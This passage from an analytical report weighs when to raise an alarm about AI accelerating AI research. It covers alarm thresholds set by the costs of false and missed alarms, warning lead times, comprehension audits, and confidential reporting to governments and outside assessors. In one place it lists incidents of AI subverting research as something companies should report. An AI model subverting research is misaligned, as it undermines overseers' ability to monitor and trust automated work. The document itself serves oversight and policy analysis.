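An interval that includes the threshold doesn't prevent a decision if we know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the chance that acceleration has passed the threshold is p. A false alarm costs F, and a missed one costs M. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. Raising the alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

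p > F / (F + M)

| Cost of a missed alarm | Chance that justifies an alarm |
|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% |
| 4 times a false alarm | 20% |
| 20 times a false alarm | 4.8% |
| 100 times a false alarm | 1% |

If we treat METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Anthropic's pace had at least doubled was roughly 40%. That is enough to justify an alarm if a missed alarm does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a false one. Anthropic's August statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was a reasonable answer to whether a doubling was more likely than not. But a decision-maker should wait until a doubling is more likely than not only if both mistakes are equally harmful.

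M is the harm that the response would have prevented, minus the cost of the response, rather than all the harm that rapid acceleration could do. Suppose rapid acceleration would do 1,000 units of harm and the response costs 10. If the response prevents all of the harm, M is 990 and a 1% chance of rapid acceleration is enough to justify the response. If it prevents only 2% of the harm, M is 10 and the chance has to be 50%. A cheap precaution that prevents very little harm can therefore be harder to justify than an expensive one that prevents most of it.

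The right threshold also depends on what response the alarm would trigger. In February, Anthropic was committed to making its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that a model fell short of full automation. A longer report is a small burden, so a small chance of full automation should be enough to trigger it. Slowing down development would be a far greater burden. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that its core business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI.

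A company with such a plan has reason to set a higher threshold than a government would. Most of the harm from a false alarm would fall on the company, through lost sales and a weaker position against its rivals, while much of the harm from a missed alarm would fall on other people. So the company and the government could agree on the evidence and the 40% but still disagree about whether to act.

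A low threshold leads to many false alarms. If someone raises the alarm whenever the chance reaches 5%, about 19 in 20 alarms at that level will be false. After several of these, people may stop responding, which is a good reason to make the first response easy enough to repeat.

### How much warning is needed

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to respond. Suppose the danger level is an uplift of 3.5, which by Greenblatt's rule doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, and an effective response takes six months to organise. Kwa's simple conversion of Anthropic's code output gives an uplift of 1.58 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.83 in the second quarter of 2026, so uplift grew by a factor of 1.79 in six months. If growth continues at this rate, the alarm has to go off at an uplift of about 1.96 (3.5 / 1.79).

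For other delays, the formula is

alarm level = danger level / 1.79^(months / 6)

| Months from the change to an effective response | Uplift at which the alarm must go off |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 1.46 |
| 12 | 1.09 |

The delay includes the time it takes to notice the change. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports came about six months apart, so a change just after one report could go unreported for six months. If the response takes another six months, the alarm has to go off at an uplift of 1.09, which none of the available sources can distinguish from no uplift. Outside review can add to the delay. For example, METR published its judgement on the models of 15 July just over 16 weeks later.

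Based on the code figures, uplift passed 1.96 around the beginning of 2026, before the February risk report and months before Anthropic published the code data. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy as human code, uplift passed 1.96 in about mid-April instead. As long as that ratio is constant, it changes when the alarm should have gone off but not the growth factor.

The growth factor is uncertain because growth slowed during those six months. If uplift had kept growing as fast as in the first three months, the alarm level would be about 1.5. At the slower rate of the last three months, it would be about 2.5. The alarm level also depends on the danger level. Anthropic's policy concerns overall progress, which Greenblatt's estimates suggest would double at an uplift of 5.3. Using 5.3 as the danger level raises the alarm level for a six-month response to about 3.

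The alarm should go off even earlier when the estimate of uplift is uncertain. The combined estimate for mid-2026 was 1.9, with about a 43% chance that the true figure was above 1.96. If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, a 5% chance is enough to justify raising the alarm. With the same uncertainty, the chance reaches 5% when the central estimate is about 1.45.

### Leading and lagging signals

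A leading indicator changes before research speeds up, and a lagging one changes afterwards. Chan and colleagues count capability evaluations as leading indicators because they show what AI could automate, whether or not a company uses it that way yet. Figures on how much work staff delegate come later, and a faster pace on a capability index comes last.

By 2026 the best leading signals were failing. Anthropic's tests of autonomy had mostly saturated by February, and in June METR had no tasks hard enough to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. How to interpret a saturated test again depends on who has the burden of proof. It is a reason to raise the alarm if the company must show that its models are below the threshold, but not if others must show that the models are above it, since saturation doesn't prove that.

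Leading signals also produce more false alarms, since a capable model may save little time in practice. So it makes sense to tie less burdensome responses to leading signals and more burdensome ones to lagging signals. For example, a company could report more often once its tests saturate, invite outside assessors when AI starts to lead a large share of its research, and restrict its own use of new models if the pace doubles.

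After its February review, METR suggested that Anthropic also report leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on various research inputs. METR's autumn assessment used the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it include models that the company never released.

Anthropic also gave METR forecasts of how a future model would perform. These forecasts matter because Anthropic based its November declaration partly on models it expected to build. If it gave such forecasts to an outside body before training each model, others could later check whether its expectations were sound.

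### Metrics without a cut-off

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues lag behind events and don't show how much automation is too much. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on productivity, agents and compute, but neither has said what values would make it limit its work. Anthropic's doubling threshold is a partial exception because it sets a number, but that number applies to the overall pace of progress rather than to any of these figures.

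In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's numerical threshold has this weakness because a better training method could cause a one-time doubling in the pace of progress on a capability index without any feedback loop. The index could also miss a feedback loop that began with gains in research judgement, which it hardly measures.

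Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, a test that doesn't require anyone to estimate acceleration. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain the model's internal workings any better than the rest of the field can. If they fail, they stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until they can explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release models.

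The audit has a clear pass or fail, and it addresses a real problem. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code with fewer review comments per line. But the audit measures whether people understand the research, not how fast the research is progressing. Staff could pass every audit while progress tripled, or fail even if progress had not sped up. Auditors would also have to judge how much understanding is enough, so choosing a cut-off would still be somewhat difficult.

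Choosing the cut-off by comparing the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed warning also answers part of the objection, because nobody has to find a special value in the data. But nobody has measured those harms, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about them too.

A more basic difficulty is that the evidence may never become clear. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report on CSET's workshop, warns that it may be hard either to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance. New data may not settle the experts' disagreement, and research could accelerate enormously in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started to operate outside it.

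People can agree to act without agreeing on a forecast. In METR's 2025 pilot, AI experts put the chance of progress becoming three times as fast before 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. If a missed alarm does 20 times as much harm as a false one, preparing is justified once the chance exceeds about 4.8%, which is a strong argument against waiting for proof. Both estimates are above that threshold, so both groups should favour preparing now, though neither would under a rule that requires a 50% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would still see no reason to act.

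### Regular reporting and outside assessors

Toner and colleagues note that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. Some governments have passed transparency rules for advanced AI, but these don't focus on signs of automated research.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting systems. They suggest that these systems first cover how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Companies would also track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Independent groups could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

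Confidential reporting would largely resolve McCandlish's objection, because a government could see the evidence without rival companies learning from it. The public would still have to trust the government's interpretation. Chan and colleagues also suggest that the figures could be reported as industry-wide totals, but these could hide a single company speeding up, which is the most important thing for an early warning to show. If one of four companies doubled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 25%.

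Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows, a proposal he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena could reveal what was redacted from the report. But it would produce the evidence only once, and an early warning needs comparable figures every few months.

Outside assessors could collect such figures repeatedly. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would get deep access to a company for at least several months and could interview staff. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn was similar in some ways, but it covered only one company, which could refuse individual requests for information.

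The timing of the checks matters as much as the access. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rules that apply only at release can take effect too late. Bodkin and colleagues also mention a proposal for a compulsory waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research, which would give assessors time to test it first. More frequent reporting would also help. If Anthropic reported every three months instead of every six, and a response still took six months, the alarm could go off at an uplift of 1.46 instead of 1.09. An uplift of 1.46 would still be hard to measure, but surveys, trials and company records have some chance of detecting it.
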